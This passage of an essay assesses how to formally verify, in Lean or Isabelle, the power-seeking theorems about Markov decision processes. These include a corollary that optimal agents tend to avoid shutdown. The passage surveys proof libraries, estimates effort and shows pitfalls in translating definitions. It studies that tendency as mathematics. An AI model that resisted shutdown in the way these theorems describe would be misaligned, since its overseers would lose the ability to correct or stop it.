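In Isabelle, *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2022) proves the corresponding formula for a general class of linear maps. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (Chevallier and Fleuriot, 2021) uses the inverse matrix to calculate the value of any policy on a finite MDP.

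Defining visits by the matrix formula avoids probabilities over infinite trajectories. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz argue against a similar shortcut in earlier work, because the textbook definition of value is the expected return along a random trajectory. They use the textbook definition and then prove that the two definitions agree.

Formal proofs about trajectories can be long. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that two learning algorithms, Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning, converge on finite MDPs. A single formula for a conditional expectation along a Markov chain took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project. The power-seeking theorems don't need this formula because they compare policies without modelling how an agent learns them.

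Existing MDP libraries usually attach a fixed reward function to the environment, whereas POWER averages over reward functions. In Lean, for example, *TorchLean* (2026) defines MDPs and Bellman operators on top of Mathlib's probability theory, with the reward as part of the MDP. An older Isabelle formalization by Johannes Hölzl is closer to a rewardless MDP. As Chevallier and Fleuriot describe it, Hölzl's work concentrates on which states an agent reaches and has no general reward function, so it also lacks a theory of optimal value.

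Hölzl, like Chevallier and Fleuriot, represents an action by its probability distribution over next states. Two actions with identical transition probabilities are then the same object, so the clause about equivalent actions in proposition 6.9 is unnecessary.

Proving the main inequality of proposition 6.6 requires only part of the theory in these libraries. A finite MDP has finitely many stationary deterministic policies, and each policy's value from a given state is a linear function of the reward vector. The optimal value is the maximum of these functions, so it is measurable, and bounded rewards make it integrable.

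Proposition 6.9 requires more because an optimal policy has to be best from every state at once. Turner and colleagues cite a textbook by Martin Puterman to show that such a policy exists. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, and Chevallier and Fleuriot, prove in Isabelle that one exists for finite MDPs with $\gamma<1$. The check is useful because Schäffeler and Abdulaziz found gaps in other proofs in the same textbook. A Lean version could use Banach's fixed-point theorem, which is in Mathlib.

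*CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) formalizes finite MDPs with stationary deterministic policies in Rocq. It also constructs a small grid world and proves that this world satisfies the paper's definition of an MDP, so the paper's theorems apply to it. The figure 1 environment could serve as the same kind of test. It has eight states and three actions, which give $3^8=6{,}561$ policies, but only 11 different visit distribution functions start at $\star$.

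None of these descriptions mentions sets of visit distribution functions, copies or non-dominated options, so a power-seeking library would have to add them. The definition of a copy involves a choice. Definition 6.2 compares the two sets of vectors separately at each discount rate, although one could also require the permutation to turn functions into functions. In environments with chance, different visit distribution functions can coincide at a single discount rate. Suppose the agent arrives at an early junction at time 1 with probability 1/3, and otherwise at a late junction at time 2. At either junction it can move to a terminal state $x$ or a terminal state $y$. The policy that takes $x$ at the early junction and $y$ at the late one has the same visit distribution at $\gamma=1/2$ as the policy that does the reverse, because

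$$\tfrac13\gamma=\tfrac23\gamma^2 \quad\text{at}\quad \gamma=\tfrac12.$$

At every other rate between 0 and 1 they differ.

The two readings of definition 6.2 still agree. If every permuted function matches some function in the other set at each $\gamma$, possibly a different one each time, then one of the finitely many candidates must match it at infinitely many values of $\gamma$. The entries are ratios of polynomials in $\gamma$, so that candidate matches everywhere. A formal proof has to include this argument or start from the reading in terms of functions.

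Formalizing propositions 6.6 and 6.9 would take an estimated 1,500 to 4,000 lines. The range is wide because showing that a converse fails also requires a suitable reward distribution and a proof that the additional option is strictly best with positive probability.

### Results at γ = 1

At $\gamma=1$ the matrix formula fails because each row of $I-P_\pi$ sums to zero, so the matrix has no inverse. The existing libraries mostly exclude this case. *TorchLean* and Zhang require $0\leq\gamma<1$, as do Schäffeler and Abdulaziz for problems without a final time step. Chevallier and Fleuriot allow $\gamma=1$ in their definition of an MDP but prove that an optimal policy exists only for $\gamma<1$.

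Turner and colleagues define the optimal policy set at $\gamma=1$ as the limit of the sets for smaller $\gamma$, so a formal proof has to show that the limit exists. By Cramer's rule, each entry of $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ is a ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$, with a numerator of degree at most $|\mathcal{S}|-1$ and a denominator of degree at most $|\mathcal{S}|$. For a fixed reward function, the difference in value between two policies at a given state is also a ratio of polynomials, and its numerator is either zero everywhere or has at most $2|\mathcal{S}|-1$ roots. There are finitely many policies and states, so above some discount rate below 1 the order of the policies at each state stops changing, and so does the optimal set.

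The recurrent state distribution (RSD) of a policy, its long-run share of time in each state, is also a limit:

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma).$$

Before the limit is taken, every entry is a ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$ and lies between 0 and 1. A ratio of polynomials that stays bounded near $\gamma=1$ has a limit there, so the RSD exists.

The main theorem about long-run behaviour in Zhang's library does not apply to these environments. It guarantees that a Markov chain has exactly one stationary distribution if every state can reach every other and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period. A terminal state violates the first condition, and alternating between two states violates the second. Zhang's contents list in *RL Theory in Lean* also includes an existence theorem based on a limit of running averages, which may be easier to adapt.

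Theorem 6.13, from which the shutdown corollary 6.14 follows, compares two sets of RSDs available from a starting state $s$. If one set contains a copy of the other and a further condition holds, policies that maximize long-run average reward tend to end up in the first set. The proof needs one more lemma, showing that any RSD that is best from $s$ belongs to some policy that is best from every state, because a policy that maximizes long-run average reward must do as well as possible from every state.

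Formalizing the results at $\gamma=1$ would take an estimated 2,000 to 5,000 lines. Someone interested mainly in shutdown could write far fewer. Once the RSDs available from a starting state are known, maximizing average reward means choosing the best from a finite list of lotteries, which the expected-utility results already cover. In figure 1, a user could calculate the list by hand, prove it correct and obtain shutdown avoidance from $\star$ without a general theory of limits. Larger environments would need more structure. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) formalizes factored MDPs, where several variables together describe a state, which might help with environments made of several similar rooms.

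### The size of the whole project

These estimates total about 4,000 to 11,000 lines. Zhang started with no knowledge of Lean and produced about 10,000 lines in three months of part-time work, with help from language models. The Isabelle development by Schäffeler and Abdulaziz has about 13,000 lines, but part of it verifies executable algorithms that the power-seeking theorems do not use.

At Zhang's pace, the work would take between five weeks and a little over three months, part-time. This may be optimistic, because Zhang followed a recent proof written with similar algorithms in mind, while anyone formalizing the power-seeking papers would also have to correct slips such as the false membership claim about figure 1 and the order of the conditions in definition 3.5. Line counts are a rough guide, since they vary with the author's style and with how much automation the proofs use.

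### What AI provers can contribute

Zhang used Gemini and ChatGPT to learn Lean, search Mathlib and prove small lemmas. In November 2025, Zhang judged that language models could not complete such a project with little human help and were mostly good at proving statements that someone had already formalized. Zhang also pointed to Gauss, an AI agent that had completed a formal proof of the strong prime number theorem. Gauss started from milestones that people had already reached and followed an 83-page blueprint, which people revised as Gauss failed or made progress. Parts of the blueprint were detailed enough to state that the absolute value of a positive number is the number itself.

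Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* gives a similar account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed a human "project manager" for the whole formalization.

Benchmark results suggest that the proofs are becoming less of an obstacle. Axiom Prover, which ranks first on a public leaderboard run by Lean, has solved 264 problems. Lean describes the problems as hard and says most can be stated with existing Mathlib definitions and perhaps a page of additional setup. Propositions 3.4 and 3.6 could be stated within that limit, though they are probably too easy for the benchmark. The definitions behind POWER would take more than a page.

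Zhang's verdict may therefore be out of date. If a person wrote the definitions and statements, current provers could probably handle orbit counting and much of the expected-utility layer with little help. The line estimates would then reflect the work of organizing and reviewing formal text more than the work of writing it.

### Checking that the formal statement is the right one

Zhang also doubted in 2025 that language models could reliably translate theorem statements into Lean, but did not measure how often they fail. The leaderboard does not measure this either, because its participants receive statements that are already formal. When an AI system writes both a manuscript and its Lean proof, the proof establishes only the Lean statement, and someone still has to check that this statement matches the claim in the text.

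The power-seeking papers contain several places where a plausible translation would go wrong. Suppose someone has defined the optimal value `optValue` for a reward vector, state and discount rate, and copies the formula for POWER directly:

```lean
noncomputable def POWER (μ : Measure (S → ℝ)) (s : S) (γ : ℝ) : ℝ :=
  (1 - γ) / γ * ∫ r, (optValue r s γ - r s) ∂μ
```

In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, so the factor in front of the integral is 0 at $\gamma=0$. It is also 0 at $\gamma=1$. Every state would therefore have POWER 0 at both ends, whereas Turner and colleagues define those values by limits. The main claim of proposition 6.12, that a state whose RSDs include a copy of another state's has at least as much POWER at $\gamma=1$ for most bounded distributions, would then be trivially true, because all states would tie. Its second part, which denies the converse, would be false, so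 a user would discover the mistake when trying to prove the whole proposition but not when proving only the main claim.

The distribution needs similar care because Lean sets the integral of a non-integrable function to 0. Omitting the requirement that rewards be bounded could therefore produce further false ties.

The papers' prose could mislead a translator too. Turner and colleagues write that at $\gamma=1$ optimal policies "ignore transient reward", but under their formal definition of the optimal set for that case, such reward still breaks ties. A translator who relied on the sentence would formalize a different set of policies from the one defined.

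Turner and Tadepalli give two formulas for the Boltzmann-rational agent. Their definition divides expected utility by the temperature, while a later example multiplies by it. Both formulas depend only on expected utilities, so theorem A.13 holds for both, and someone could copy the wrong one into a proof assistant and still prove the theorem.

Worked examples catch many such errors. With independent uniform rewards, $r_{\searrow}$ should have POWER 2/3 at every discount rate from 0 to 1, and trying to prove this in Lean would expose the faulty definition above. Examples where a theorem should not apply are just as useful. For example, the four-state environment in which seeking POWER is a detour would reveal a definition of copies that wrongly allowed three-way cycles.

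People can delegate the steps of a proof more safely than its definitions. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem he still had small doubts about. Johan Commelin led a team that verified the proof in Lean, reportedly with only minor corrections and without fully understanding it. But a team that did not understand the definition of POWER could formalize it wrongly and then verify many correct theorems about a different quantity.

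Formal proofs also make it easier to find out which assumptions matter. According to the presentation *Lean*, Terence Tao found a small gap in one of his papers when Lean rejected a step that needed $n>3$, although he had assumed only $n>2$. Tao also changed a constant in a formalized theorem from 12 to 11 and, by his account, about 90 per cent of the code still worked. Someone with a formal version of the power-seeking papers could similarly drop the requirement that permutations be involutions and see which proofs still work. The code for proposition 3.4 would not change, since the proposition allows any permutation, but the proof of proposition 6.9 would have to fail, as the four-state environment shows.
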